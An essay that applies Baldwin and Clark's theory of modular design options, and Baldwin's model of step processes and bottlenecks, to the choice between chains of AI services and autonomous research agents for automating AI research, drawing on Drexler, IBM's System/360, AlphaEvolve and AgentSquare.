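# Modular and Integrated Designs in Industry History, and What They Suggest for Automating AI Research

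## Services and agents as two ways to automate AI research

Anyone who makes a complex product, such as a computer or a car, has to decide how far to divide it. The design can be modular, with parts that separate teams develop on their own, or integrated, with parts that depend on one another so closely that one team has to design them together. Two theories from the study of industries try to explain when each design works better. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on the options that separable parts create, above all the option to replace one part and keep the rest. Clayton Christensen argued that integrated designs win while products fall short of what users need, and that modular designs win once products are good enough. AI laboratories now face a similar decision, because they have begun to delegate AI development to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published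 in June 2026, reports that the company delegates a growing share of this work, though not yet the whole design of a successor.

### One project, two designs

Training software adjusts a language model's parameters in a very large number of small steps. Occasionally an unusual batch of data produces a step so large that it damages the model, so engineers cap the step size, usually with one cap for the whole network. Suppose a researcher begins a small, ordinary project to find out whether giving each layer its own cap produces a better model for the same amount of computation.

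The laboratory could pass the proposal through a chain of AI services. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task on request, with bounded resources, and returns a result. A literature service takes the question and returns a list of earlier experiments with layer-by-layer caps. The next service uses the list to form a hypothesis precise enough to be proved wrong, for instance that separate caps will lower the final error of a small model by at least one percent. An experiment-design service writes a specification that fixes the baseline, the model sizes, the number of repeated runs and the computing budget. A coding service changes the training software to match, another service launches the runs and returns the logs, and an analysis service compares the error curves. Finally, a review service checks the whole file for faults. Each service depends only on the document it receives,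 not on how the other services work internally.

Or the laboratory could give the proposal, a budget and a deadline to a research agent, a system that pursues a research goal over many steps that it chooses itself. The agent might read three papers, write some code and run a ten-minute trial. If it found that only the first two layers ever reach their caps, it might return to the papers with a new question and drop half of the experiment it had planned. The agent does the same kinds of work as the chain, but in no fixed order, and nobody decides in advance what each step passes to the next.

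The two designs handle unexpected results differently. If the whole benefit comes from the first two layers, the analysis service in the chain cannot discover this, because the logs contain only the overall error, as specified. Somebody has to rewrite the specification and run the job through the chain again. The agent can add the missing measurement as it works. However, if the agent misreads a paper at the start, it may repeat the mistake in its code, its analysis and its check of its own results, whereas a separate reviewer has at least some chance of catching it. The chain is also easier to upgrade, because the laboratory can replace the literature service with a better one without changing the other six.

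### Parts and interfaces

These are differences of architecture, meaning how a system is divided into parts and how those parts interact. Ulrich (1995) defined the architecture of a manufactured product as the arrangement of its functions, the mapping from functions to physical components, and the specification of the interfaces between components that interact. The Open Group's *Product Architecture* still repeats this definition. An interface is where two parts meet, including what passes between them.

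In modular design, people can develop the parts separately because they fixed the interfaces in advance. Ulrich's example is a trailer, whose hitch is an interface. As long as the ball on the car and the socket on the trailer have the agreed size, the firms that make the car and the trailer never need to speak to each other. Langlois (1999) describes the purpose as managing complexity by replacing a tangle of connections with discrete pieces that interact only through standardized interfaces.

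Now suppose a designer wants the lightest possible trailer and makes the outer shell carry the load as well as keep off the rain. A thinner wall or a wider door then weakens the trailer, so the designer has to work out the shell and the structure together. This is integrated design, in which the right form of one part depends on the form of another. According to The Open Group's guide, combining many functions in a few components can optimize performance, but a later modification may require a significant redesign.

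Like the hitch, the specification in the project on layer caps lets the coding and analysis services develop separately but limits what can pass between them. The chain of services stalled because its interface had no way to pass along the one measurement that mattered.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The best-known argument for the service design is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that predates AI systems capable of attempting either design. Drexler wanted to replace a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself until it surpasses people at everything. He called his alternative comprehensive AI services.

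Drexler starts from research and development, a process whose component tasks people can inspect, rearrange and automate one at a time. If advances in AI allow the gradual automation of all human tasks, AI will gradually take over the parts of AI research that people still perform, speeding up its own development as it does so. This had begun by 2017, when researchers had automated the search for good training settings, network designs and rules for updating network parameters. People still had to define the space in which these programs searched, and Drexler expected that dependence on human insight to last for some time.

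In Drexler's model, AI improves through services that build other services. These development services interpret a client's request, suggest implementations, build and test them, and monitor them in use. A few of the services they produce are then used in development, so the technology improves faster and faster without any system modifying itself. Drexler separates development from application for practical reasons as well as for safety. A translation service doesn't need the machinery that built it, and developers can test a stable, single-purpose product far more thoroughly before release than one that keeps changing.

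In this scheme, agents are "useful products, not necessary components" of research automation. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a service as the performance of a task in bounded time with bounded resources. By that description, a self-driving car is both a service and an agent, since it plans and acts toward a goal. A translation system that turns one string of characters into another is a service but not an agent, however much knowledge of history or chemistry it uses. Drexler also concedes in the 2019 report that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

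So the proposal rules out less than its reputation suggests. Drexler argued against self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. A research agent with one project, one budget and one deadline would pass his own test for a service. His argument still favors dividing the project further over giving it to one such agent, because he thought developers generally do better when they build, test and combine differentiated components.

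Automating every task in a project need not automate the project, because something has to decide which task comes next. Drexler answers that coordination is one more service, and he repeats the point in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. But a coordinator that chooses every step through weeks of work meets the definition of a research agent. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* partly answers this by dividing up the coordination too. Competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialized systems carry out bounded tasks with set authority and resources, and monitors report problems. This keeps any one system from running the whole project, but it requires a person to decide whenever the plan forks. That is reasonable for building a spacecraft, Drexler's own example, but slow for an experiment whose plan may change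 every hour. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has raised a more basic objection to Drexler's report, that many complex tasks do not easily break down into separable subtasks.

### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model, and says little about foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. About four years later, Matthew Barnett criticized the report mainly for this omission. It had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, with as little computing as the task allowed, though he granted that Drexler may not have intended this. That approach makes sense when training takes little computing, but it becomes extremely wasteful when adequate performance requires an enormous training run.

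Barnett illustrated the point with invented figures, in which automating any single task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and about $1 trillion with the general model. With costs like these, many tasks would be automated soon after the general model was built, and only a few firms could afford to build one. Barnett did not expect specialization to disappear, since a general model costs more to run than a small one. A firm that has adapted a model to translation, for example, has good reason to compress it afterwards.

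Drexler has accepted much of this. After the release of GPT-4, he wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but that language models showed one general technology could provide many distinct services. He also conceded that they significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that one general agent would have to be more complex than a collection of services. He still kept the idea of AI services. The same model can translate in one place and write code in another, and each use can still be a bounded task.

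His more recent position gives large models a job of their own. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, argues that they will come to specialize in understanding requests and directing smaller models, so that generality becomes one specialty among others. Part of the case is arithmetic. The cost of training rises with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers do best to increase the text in proportion to the parameters. Cost therefore rises roughly with the square of model size:

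cost ∝ parameters × text, and text ∝ parameters, so cost ∝ parameters².

A model one tenth the size takes about one hundredth as much computing. The computing needed for one model of 500 billion parameters would thus be enough for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. This calculation covers only computing and does not show whether a hundred smaller models can do what the large one does. Drexler attributes the limited results so far to other requirements. Specialized models need experts to select data and judge outputs, and a system of many models has to keep track of context between them. He expects AI systems to take over much of this coordination. That expectation matters a good deal, because lost context is what stalled the chain of services in the project on layer caps.

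Foundation models also make the seven services less separate, because all seven may now use the same model. The design is still modular at the level of tasks, since each service has its own harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, context and control flow), and the laboratory can rewrite the review service's harness without changing anything else. But a blind spot in the shared model may affect both a hypothesis and its review, and a new version of the model changes all seven services at once.

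### Three distinctions

The choice between services and agents is easy to confuse with two other choices. MacDuffie (2013) criticizes a similar confusion in research on industries, where scholars mix up modularity as a property of products, as a process, and as a frame for thinking, and so make contradictory predictions. They can cite Apple's iPod as proof that modular products cut costs and speed up innovation, or as proof that success came from integrating the device with the iTunes software. Both readings may be right about different aspects of the product.

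In automated research, services and agents differ in the bounds of their tasks and in whether the system chooses its own steps. A design is modular if people can develop its parts separately, and integrated if they can't. A third distinction, ownership, is whether one firm carries out all the successive stages of production, which economists call vertical integration, or many firms share them.

A service or a system of agents can have either a modular or an integrated design. A translation service performs a bounded task, but its design is integrated if it is a single network with no part that a separate team could develop on its own. A laboratory could build a modular system of agents by assigning the literature to one agent, the experiments to another and the review to a third, letting each choose its own steps, and allowing them to exchange only reports in a fixed format. In Biomni, a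 biomedical research system from Stanford that Drexler discusses in his 2025 essay, a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, many of which the developers can upgrade without rebuilding the rest.

Whether a design is modular or integrated does not determine who owns its parts. A laboratory that writes its seven services in-house has a modular system and no outside suppliers. A start-up that builds a research agent around a rented model depends on another firm for the most important part of its product, even if the model and the rest of the agent must be adjusted to each other so much that the design is closer to integrated. MacDuffie finds that confusing design with ownership is especially common in discussions of globalization, where writers cite modularity as a driver of outsourcing. The same error in AI would be to treat a test in which one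 agent outperformed several as evidence about whether to buy or build.

### From industries to laboratories

We can apply the theories of Baldwin and Clark and of Christensen to automated AI research by treating the automated research system as the product, the laboratory as its customer, and the research tasks as its components. The interfaces are the specifications, code, data and reports that pass from task to task. The product performs well if it gives the laboratory sound research in an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. A performance shortfall exists as long as the best available system does less than the laboratory needs.

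This mapping is an analogy, and only evidence from AI research can show how far it holds. The theories came from studying products and industries, especially computers. Baldwin recalls that she and Clark set out in the mid-1980s to understand the success of Sun, a computer maker that developed proprietary technologies and then practically gave them away. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* uses the example of desktop computers, where Apple's integrated machines were the best in the 1980s but the open-standard architecture of Windows machines became dominant in the 1990s, once functionality was good enough.

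An automated research system differs from a desktop computer in ways that could matter to both theories. People who bought desktop computers had rarely built them, but an AI laboratory may both build and use its research system, in which case it can change an interface without persuading an outside supplier. A single language model can also fill every component role in the research system, whereas a disk drive or keyboard could not replace a computer's other parts. Finally, the system is used to develop its own replacement, so the design a laboratory chooses today may affect how quickly the rival design improves.

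## How separable parts create options

A laboratory that builds an automated research system will redesign it many times, usually without knowing beforehand which changes will help. Computer makers had the same problem. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) say that engineers divide a design to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to accommodate future uncertainty. Their theory of options is about the uncertainty.

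### A redesign as a gamble

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something. Someone with an option to buy a share at $50 makes money if the price rises to $60, and lets the option lapse if the price falls to $40. Designers have a similar option whenever they can try a new version of a part and keep the old one if the new one is worse. The part's option value is how much that choice is worth.

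*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) gives the example of a computer with four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Engineers redesign all four, and each new component is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. The maker has to accept or reject the redesign as a whole if the component designs depend on one another, but if the computer is modular, the maker can keep the old version of any component whose replacement is worth less. Design rules, the shared constraints that let separately made modules work together, guarantee that the old component still fits.

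Baldwin works through one outcome in which the drive and the screen improve while the board and the packaging get worse. In the integrated computer, the gains and losses cancel, so the redesign is worth nothing. The maker of the modular computer keeps only the two improvements and gains $40.

Each design's expected value is the average over sixteen equally likely outcomes. The integrated redesign is worth $80 in the one case where every component improves and $40 in the four cases where only three do. In the other eleven, the redesign adds no value, and the maker can keep the old computer.

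expected gain, taken whole = (1/16 × 80) + (4/16 × 40) = 15

expected gain, part by part = 4 × (1/2 × 20) = 40

The advantage does not depend on these particular odds. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1973 that a portfolio of options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole portfolio. For two parts whose redesigns change the product's value by a and b, this amounts to the following inequality:

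max(a + b, 0) ≤ max(a, 0) + max(b, 0)

The two sides are equal when a and b have the same sign, and the right side is larger when one part improves and the other gets worse. Since the inequality holds for every outcome, it holds for any probabilities.

However, the modular design gains nothing extra unless a redesign sometimes improves some parts and worsens others. If all four components always improved or worsened together, the redesign would be worth either +$80 or −$80, and both designs would have an expected gain of $40. The seven research services could easily behave this way if they share a foundation model, because a new version may improve them all at once. The option to reject the upgrade for one service would then be worth little.

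Options are also worth more when outcomes vary more. If each new component were worth either $40 more or $40 less than the old one, instead of $20, the average redesign would still add no value, but the expected gain from the modular computer would double to $80, because the maker keeps the larger gains and rejects the larger losses. Baldwin contrasts this with a step process, in which every step is necessary and variation in any step does harm.

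### The net option value of a module

Three things determine what the option to redesign a module is worth, according to Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*: the module's technical potential, the cost of running design experiments on it, and its visibility to other modules. Their book *Design Rules* (2000) combines these in a formula for net option value:

NOV = the largest value, over all choices of k, of [σ × √n × Q(k) − c × k − Z]

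- σ is the technical potential, a measure of how widely the results of a redesign vary for each unit of the module's size.
- n is the size of the module, which we can think of as the number of design decisions inside it.
- k is the number of trials, or independent attempts at a new version.
- Q(k) is the expected value of the best of k random draws from a standard bell curve, with zero in place of the best draw when all of them are negative, because the designer then keeps the old version.
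- c is the cost of one trial.
- Z is the cost of retesting the modules that depend on this one.

Q(k) rises quickly at first and then slowly, from about 0.40 for one trial to 0.68 for two, 1.17 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) describes a similar slowdown in a different model of trial and error. In that model, each attempt draws a new production cost at random between 0 and 1, and the producer adopts it if it is lower than the current cost. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so the next improvement takes about twice as long to find.

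Each extra trial adds less value than the one before but costs the same, so a designer should stop at some point. When to stop depends mostly on the cost of a trial. Suppose σ√n is 100 and no other module depends on this one. If a trial costs 20, three trials are best, giving a net option value of about 29. If it costs only 0.1, the net value is about 241 after a hundred trials, and more trials would still raise it.

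Visibility lowers the value of replacing a module, because the modules that depend on it must be retested. If retesting costs 40, the designer facing expensive trials should leave the module alone, since the option is worth only 29 before that cost. In the chain of services from the project on layer caps, the format of the experiment specification is highly visible because the coding, analysis and review services all read it. Even a clearly better format might not justify checking everything that relies on the old one. The literature service is much easier to replace if the new one returns the same kind of list.

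The square root in the formula accounts for the gain from splitting a design. Suppose a redesign changes n decisions, and each change raises or lowers the value of the product by a random amount, independently of the others. The variances add up to nσ², so the typical spread of the total is σ√n. If designers divide the product into m equal modules, each module contains n/m decisions and has a spread of σ√(n/m). Adding the options on all m modules gives:

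m × σ√(n/m) × Q(k) = √m × σ√n × Q(k)

Four modules therefore have twice the option value of the undivided design, and 25 modules have five times as much. The engineers need not have any better ideas for this to happen. In the undivided design, good and bad decisions cancel before anyone can choose between them, whereas modules let the designer throw out some of the bad ones first. (Baldwin's four components do a little better than double, at 40 against 15, because a gamble with only two outcomes does not follow a bell curve.)

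In a thought experiment based on an IBM computer, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one, or more. A system with 25 modules and 25 trials of each would reach about that figure. Splitting the system multiplies its value by five, and making 25 trials of each module instead of one multiplies it by nearly five again. The comparison favors the modular system, since the makers of an integrated system can also try more than once.

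Splitting a design also has costs. Clark and Baldwin approximate the value of a modular system as the sum of its modules' net option values minus the cost of creating the architecture. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, extend the model to designs whose value changes over time and note that the cost of design rules usually rises with the number of modules. Going from four equal modules to sixteen doubles the option value but raises the number of pairs that might need an interface from 6 to 120, so at some point another division costs more than the option value it adds.

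### When the integrated design wins

The four-component example leaves out the main reason for integrated design, which is that people who design parts together may find something better than any combination of separate parts. Suppose that joint design adds a fixed amount g to the value of every integrated redesign. The maker will now also accept the six outcomes in which two components improve and two get worse. For any g up to $40, the expected gain is:

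15 + (11/16) × g

This equals the modular design's $40 when g is about $36, so the joint-design gain has to be nearly as large as the gain from two successful components. That is demanding but not absurd for a product like the trailer, whose outer shell also carries the load.

Modules that do not fit together can also reverse the result. Suppose the four components form a chain with three interfaces, each of which fails with probability p, and the maker must give up the whole gain if any of them fails. The expected gain is then $40 × (1 − p)³, which falls to the integrated design's $15 when p is about 28 percent. This break-even rate drops to about 15 percent if every component has an interface with every other, making six interfaces. With three interfaces, it drops to about 12 percent if a failure also does $40 of damage to the working product.

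These thresholds come from an invented example and don't measure how often real interfaces fail, but they show why the quality of the design rules matters so much. Baldwin warns that designers may divide a new system into parts before they understand how the parts depend on each other.

### Several attempts at the whole

A team with an integrated design can make several complete attempts and keep the best one. Research agents make this easy, since a laboratory can start four copies on the same project and use whichever result is best. The comparison with modules is fair only if both designs get the same number of attempts. For Baldwin's computer, with independent attempts and no joint-design gain, the expected gains are:

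| Attempts | Best complete redesign | Best version of each component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $40 |
| 2 | $26 | $60 |
| 3 | $34 | $70 |
| 4 | $40 | $75 |

Four attempts at the complete integrated design are worth about as much as one attempt at each module. Four attempts at each module yield $75. The integrated team would need about 32 complete attempts to match that, because only one in sixteen gets all four components right. A modular team can combine the drive from its first attempt with the screen from its third.

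Designers can thus make repeated trials with either design, but only modules let them mix and match the results. For up to four attempts, the joint-design gain needed to cancel this advantage stays between $35 and $38. After a very large number of attempts, both designs approach the maximum of $80 and the advantage disappears.

Independence between trials matters here as well. Four agents that run the same model on the same question may all misread the same paper, and then the best of the four is hardly better than the first. Four versions of a literature service built on one model may also share a fault. Whichever design a laboratory chooses, it needs some source of variety to get the full value of repeated trials.

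### IBM's System/360

The central historical case in *Design Rules* is IBM's System/360. The book also draws on Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and the Unix operating system. Baldwin and Clark started with Sun and had a model of option value by 1992. They came to System/360 later, when they traced modularity back to its origins. In the early 1960s, computer makers had to design each new system from scratch, and only new systems could use new technologies. As the machines grew more complex, older systems and programs became harder to support. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) summarizes Baldwin and Clark's account of how IBM solved this problem with System/360, the first modular family of computers.

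IBM decided to build a single set of processors for all its markets and make them binary-compatible, meaning that a program written for one would run unchanged on the others. Customers could now buy a faster processor and keep their software, which in the theory's terms gave them an option. Previously, they had to weigh the benefit of a new computer against the cost of rewriting all their programs, and that cost was now close to zero.

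IBM also standardized the connections between the processor and other equipment. This let other firms make plug-compatible peripherals, which customers could attach to a System/360 without IBM's permission. IBM did not want this and claimed to own the interfaces, but they were too simple to patent, so the company could only sue after the fact. The courts eventually decided most of the questions in IBM's favor, but by then the new firms were established and IBM's customers expected open interfaces.

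Twelve new subindustries appeared in the computer industry between 1965 and 1975. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered, and 80 percent of them made modules rather than complete systems. That year, the combined market value of the firms in this modular cluster passed IBM's. IBM had paid for the design rules but did not keep all of the valuable options that the design created.

The case fits the theory well but can't prove it. Baldwin later conceded that she and Clark had inferred a cause from a sequence of events in a sample of one. They had also assumed, without much thought, that the boundaries between firms would follow the boundaries between modules. Baldwin and Lyra Colfer examined this assumption in a review of 142 cases and found that it held in about two-thirds of them. That reasonably supports the claim about firms, but it doesn't bear on whether the options were worth as much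 as the formula implies.

Software provides some more direct evidence that separable parts are easier to change. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) followed a successful commercial product through six major releases over 15 years and measured how closely its source files depended on each other by tracing function calls between them. Tightly coupled files were more likely to survive into the next release, which the paper interprets as a sign that developers found them hard to remove. These files also underwent more surprise changes to their dependencies that were unrelated to new features. The files added in each release were considerably more modular than the existing design. The study covers only one product, and tightly coupled files may also survive because they are important. But it tests the mechanism file by file, which the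 history of System/360 cannot do.

*The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) tried the valuation method on a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to compare ways of dividing software. The option values agreed with Parnas's conclusions about which design was better. This is a useful check on the method, although Parnas had chosen the program to illustrate modularity.

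### The gaps in the theory

Baldwin has since written about the theory's shortcomings, the most important of which is the difficulty of finding the modules. The standard tool is a design structure matrix, a square table that lists every design task along both sides and marks each pair in which one depends on the other. Clusters of marks show which tasks belong together. To fill in the table, somebody has to ask the people doing each task what work or information they need from others, and they may not know everything they depend on. One overlooked dependency can cause delays, cost overruns or the failure of the system. Most companies therefore skip the exercise and wait for hidden dependencies to appear as bugs and bottlenecks. The method also needs a process that is already running, so designers can't apply it to a system that nobody has built.

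Cai and Sullivan, in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, show how easily experts miss dependencies. They wrote a program that computes the matrix from a logical description of the design decisions. When they ran it on previously published designs, they found oversights in another team's matrix and in one of their own. They also report a potentially serious omission in Baldwin and Clark's formula. Replacing one module may force a change in a second, which forces a change in a third. The formula leaves these indirect effects out of the cost of switching, so it overstates net option values where such chains are common.

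Another gap is that the technical potential σ is hard to estimate. Financial analysts can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but new disk drive designs aren't traded on an exchange, so they have no such prices. According to Baldwin, practitioners' most common question was where to get σ, and she came to believe that for many technologies there is no reliable answer. Her later work therefore relies on propositions that hold for any probabilities, such as Merton's inequality. These show that splitting adds option value, but not whether that value exceeds the cost of the design rules.

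Baldwin also doubts that engineers can value changes one at a time. *Design Rules* listed six basic moves, such as splitting a module, substituting a new version or adding a new module, and gave a formula for each. Designers hardly ever used them. Baldwin now thinks people plan changes in bundles, because one change may be worthless without another. The same objection applies to net option value, which adds up values module by module and so assumes each module has a value by itself.

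Automated research might close some of these gaps. A laboratory can run twenty versions of a coding service on the same hundred tasks and measure how much the results vary, giving it an estimate of σ that a disk drive designer could not get. It can also trace dependencies in code automatically, as MacCormack and colleagues did with function calls. But many dependencies between research services lie in the content they exchange. An analysis service may work well only because the coding service happens to record errors for each layer, although no specification requires it. A function-call map would not show that dependency, and the laboratory might discover it only after replacing the coding service.

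### Modules, trials and tests in AI research

When we apply the theory to automated AI research, each service in the chain, together with its harness, is a module. A trial is a new version of the service, perhaps with different instructions, different tools or a different model. A test is a procedure that ranks the new version against the old one.

*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* lists five conditions for design options: the outcome is uncertain beforehand, people can rank outcomes afterwards, they can act on the ranking, the process costs something, and one person's use of the result does not exclude another's. Versions of a research service clearly meet all of these except, in some cases, the ranking condition. A laboratory can rank coding services by whether their programs pass a set of tests. But ranking two hypothesis services may require months of experiments, and an option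 to keep the better version is worth little if nobody can tell which one is better.

The benefit of modularity also depends on whether each module has its own test. Suppose a laboratory has four versions of each of seven services, or 28 versions in all. If each service has a reliable separate test, 28 fairly small tests are enough. If the only reliable test is the quality of a finished project, every trial requires a whole project, and the modular design no longer allows small experiments. If the versions also interact, so that the best coding service depends on the choice of analysis service, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations to consider.

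AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows what happens when the test is automatic and takes few resources. A person supplies a computer program, marks the sections that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores each version. Gemini language models then propose changes, the evaluation function scores the results, and a database stores promising programs for the models to build on. Google DeepMind reported that one resulting scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

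In the formula, AlphaEvolve has a very small c. Most proposals can be useless, because rejecting one takes only a run of the evaluation function, and the system can keep going long after a human team would have stopped. This supports the part of the theory about repeated trials more strongly than the part about modules. The evaluation function is a fixed interface, and Google could replace the language models behind it without changing the scoring, but the programs themselves need not consist of modules.

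AlphaEvolve may even get some of the benefit of mixing and matching without modules. It shows the language model several earlier programs, so the model can combine ideas from them. An engineer who wanted to put the drive from one integrated computer into another would have to redesign much of the machine. A language model may be able to make the equivalent change to a program in seconds, and the evaluation function will show whether it worked. If models become good at merging complete attempts, integrated designs will gain part of the advantage shown in the table above. Merging is still less certain than swapping modules, since each merged program may fail.

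AgentSquare, a 2024 project by Yu Shang and colleagues, tested recombination on agents themselves. The researchers divided the designs of existing language-model agents into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, and gave each module a standard input and output format. A search procedure then alternated between writing new versions of modules and recombining modules from different agents. It used a language model to predict which combinations would perform poorly and skipped them. Across six benchmarks, including web tasks and games, the resulting agents outperformed the best known human designs by an average of 17.2 percent.

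This is close to a direct experiment on Baldwin and Clark's idea, because the researchers created design rules and then used the options those rules provided. But human designers had tried far fewer combinations, so the 17.2 percent includes the benefit of more trials as well as of mixing and matching. A cleaner comparison would give the same budget to a search over complete agents with no fixed internal interfaces. The benchmarks also had quick, automatic scores, and the language models of 2024 needed more help from a harness with separate planning and memory than later models do. A stronger model may handle planning, reasoning and memory together, in which case the harm from a fixed boundary between them could outweigh the benefit of the options it creates.

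## How necessary steps and bottlenecks favour integration

The option to reject a new part is useful only if the product can do without it. A laboratory can reject a new literature service and keep the old one, but it can't finish an experiment without running it and analyzing the results. If either step is slow, the whole project is slow. Baldwin models this kind of work in her 2017 excerpts from the draft of *Design Rules, Volume 2*, the same paper that contains the four-component computer. She contrasts step processes, in which every step is necessary, with platform systems, which have a core to which users can add optional parts, keeping only those that are worth their cost.

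### The slowest step

The value of a step process depends on how much work gets through all of its steps:

value of a step process ∝ E[min(q₁, q₂, …, q_N)]

Here q₁ is the amount the first step can handle in a given period, q₂ the amount the second can handle, and so on for all N steps. E means the average over possible outcomes. The step with the smallest capacity is the bottleneck, and making any other step faster doesn't increase total output.

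Suppose each step of a research process can handle either 8 or 12 experiments a week, with equal probability and independently of the others. A process with one step completes 10 a week on average. With two steps, it completes 12 only when both have a good week, which happens one time in four, so the average is 9. With four steps, all of them have a good week only one time in sixteen, and the average drops to 8.25. A chain of seven services would average about 8.03, barely more than the 8 it completes in its worst week, although no single step has become slower.

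If each step instead handles either 5 or 15 experiments, one step still averages 10, but four steps together complete only about 5.6 on average.

Baldwin proves that both effects hold whatever the probabilities. Adding a step or increasing the variation in an existing one can only lower expected output or leave it unchanged, unless managers address the bottlenecks. This is because a bad week at one step holds back the whole process, while a good week doesn't raise output if the other steps can't keep up.

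Dividing work can still be worthwhile, because specialized steps are usually faster. In the example, four steps match a single step if each is about 21 percent faster than before. Nineteenth-century factories gained far more. Singer made fewer than 1,000 sewing machines in 1856, and two factories made 500,000 in 1880. But as the number of steps grew, Singer's managers lost control of the flow of work between steps. Firms responded by hiring timekeepers, stock clerks and planners to find and widen the current bottleneck.

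### Why variation helps a platform

For a platform system, Baldwin replaces the minimum with a sum of options:

value of a platform system ∝ P × [E max(a₁, 0; k₁) + E max(a₂, 0; k₂) + …]

P is 1 if the core works and 0 if it doesn't. Each term in the brackets is the option value of one optional part after k attempts, before subtracting costs, so the square-root gain from splitting a design applies here too.

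Suppose a design has four optional parts, with one attempt at each, and each attempt is equally likely to add 2 or subtract 2. This is the same spread as 8 or 12 around an average of 10. Users keep the good parts and leave out the bad ones, so each part adds 1 on average and the four together add 4. If the spread widens to 5 in either direction, the total rises to 10, whereas the same widening cut the output of the four-step process from 8.25 to 5.6.

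In a step process, the other steps limit the benefit of a good result, but a bad result does its full damage. In a platform system, a good result brings its full benefit, and a bad one is worth zero at worst. The manager of a platform can therefore encourage wild experiments as long as they can't harm the core, while the manager of a step process should try to make every step as predictable as possible.

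### Buffers and movable capacity

Where managers can't make a step predictable, they can put a buffer after it, such as a stock of half-finished goods that the next step can draw on during a bad week. If the stocks in the four-step example are large enough to even out good and bad weeks over a month, so that only four-week totals matter, average output rises from 8.25 to about 9 experiments a week. In Baldwin's terms, buffers make a step process modular, because a change in one step no longer forces an immediate change in the next.

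Buffers tie up money and delay each item. Toyota also regarded them as waste because they remove the pressure to find out why a step varies. In research, a queue of finished runs awaiting analysis takes up little storage, but the laboratory has to plan its next experiments before it knows the results of the last ones.

AI services offer another remedy that a steel mill lacks, since a blast furnace can't roll steel. If one foundation model performs all four steps, the laboratory can shift computing from a fast step to a slow one. If capacity can be moved perfectly, output equals the average of the four steps instead of the minimum, and the process is back to 10 experiments a week. A chain of services can do this if somebody watches the queues, and a research agent does it by spending longer on whatever is holding up the project. Neither can shift capacity to a step that the model can't perform,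 so that step is likely to be the bottleneck once the others share capacity.

### Bottlenecks with separate owners

In the cases so far, one manager could act on every bottleneck. Baldwin next considers two firms, one that makes a product and another that sells it. As long as neither has a bottleneck, they can cooperate through the market. The seller advertises and orders more, which makes it worthwhile for the producer to buy labor-saving machines. The producer then lowers its price, which gives the seller a reason to advertise again.

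This fails if the producer can't make more. The advertising then creates demand that nobody can meet, and the seller loses what it spent. The seller could offer to pay for extra capacity, but sales can't grow until the producer fixes its bottleneck, so the producer can demand a large share of the gain in return. Economists call this holdup, and a seller that expects it has less reason to invest.

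Even if neither firm demands payment, both may do nothing. Suppose that a program to find and remove bottlenecks costs each firm 2 and brings each 10, but only if both carry it out. Each gains 8 if both invest, but a firm that invests alone loses 2, so neither has a reason to go first. A contract might cover one known bottleneck, but fixing it exposes another elsewhere, and the firms then have to negotiate again.

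Under common ownership, a manager can fix whichever step is slowest without asking another firm's permission. Baldwin uses this to explain why vertically integrated corporations overtook their rivals in many American industries in the late nineteenth century. Common ownership also has drawbacks, including managers who expand the firm to increase their own power, and she notes that large corporations were only as efficient as competition forced them to be.

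This argument supports vertical integration but does not by itself support integrated design, because a single owner can also fix the bottlenecks in a modular system.

Besides warning against dividing a system too early, Baldwin points out that designing steps together can bring savings by allowing a continuous flow. In early steel plants, the blast furnace, the converter that turned iron into steel, and the rolling mill were separate modules. Engineers later learned to pass the metal along while it was still molten, which saved a great deal but tied the three stages together. The chain of services incurs a similar loss whenever context goes missing at a handover.

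Continuous flow limits the options a manufacturer can offer. Henry Ford's assembly line made cars very cheaply but gave buyers few choices. General Motors had less efficient lines and more expensive cars, but it introduced new features and styling every year. By the 1920s, buyers valued that choice more than the savings from buying a Ford.

### The computer industry changes shape

Baldwin sees the same exchange of efficiency for options in the computer industry, on a much larger scale. In the mid-1990s, Andy Grove, who ran Intel, described how the industry had changed from vertical firms to horizontal layers. The older firms, such as IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation, each made their own chips, computers, operating systems and applications. In the new industry, most firms worked in a single layer, and customers combined products from several layers. Grove did not know what had caused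 the change.

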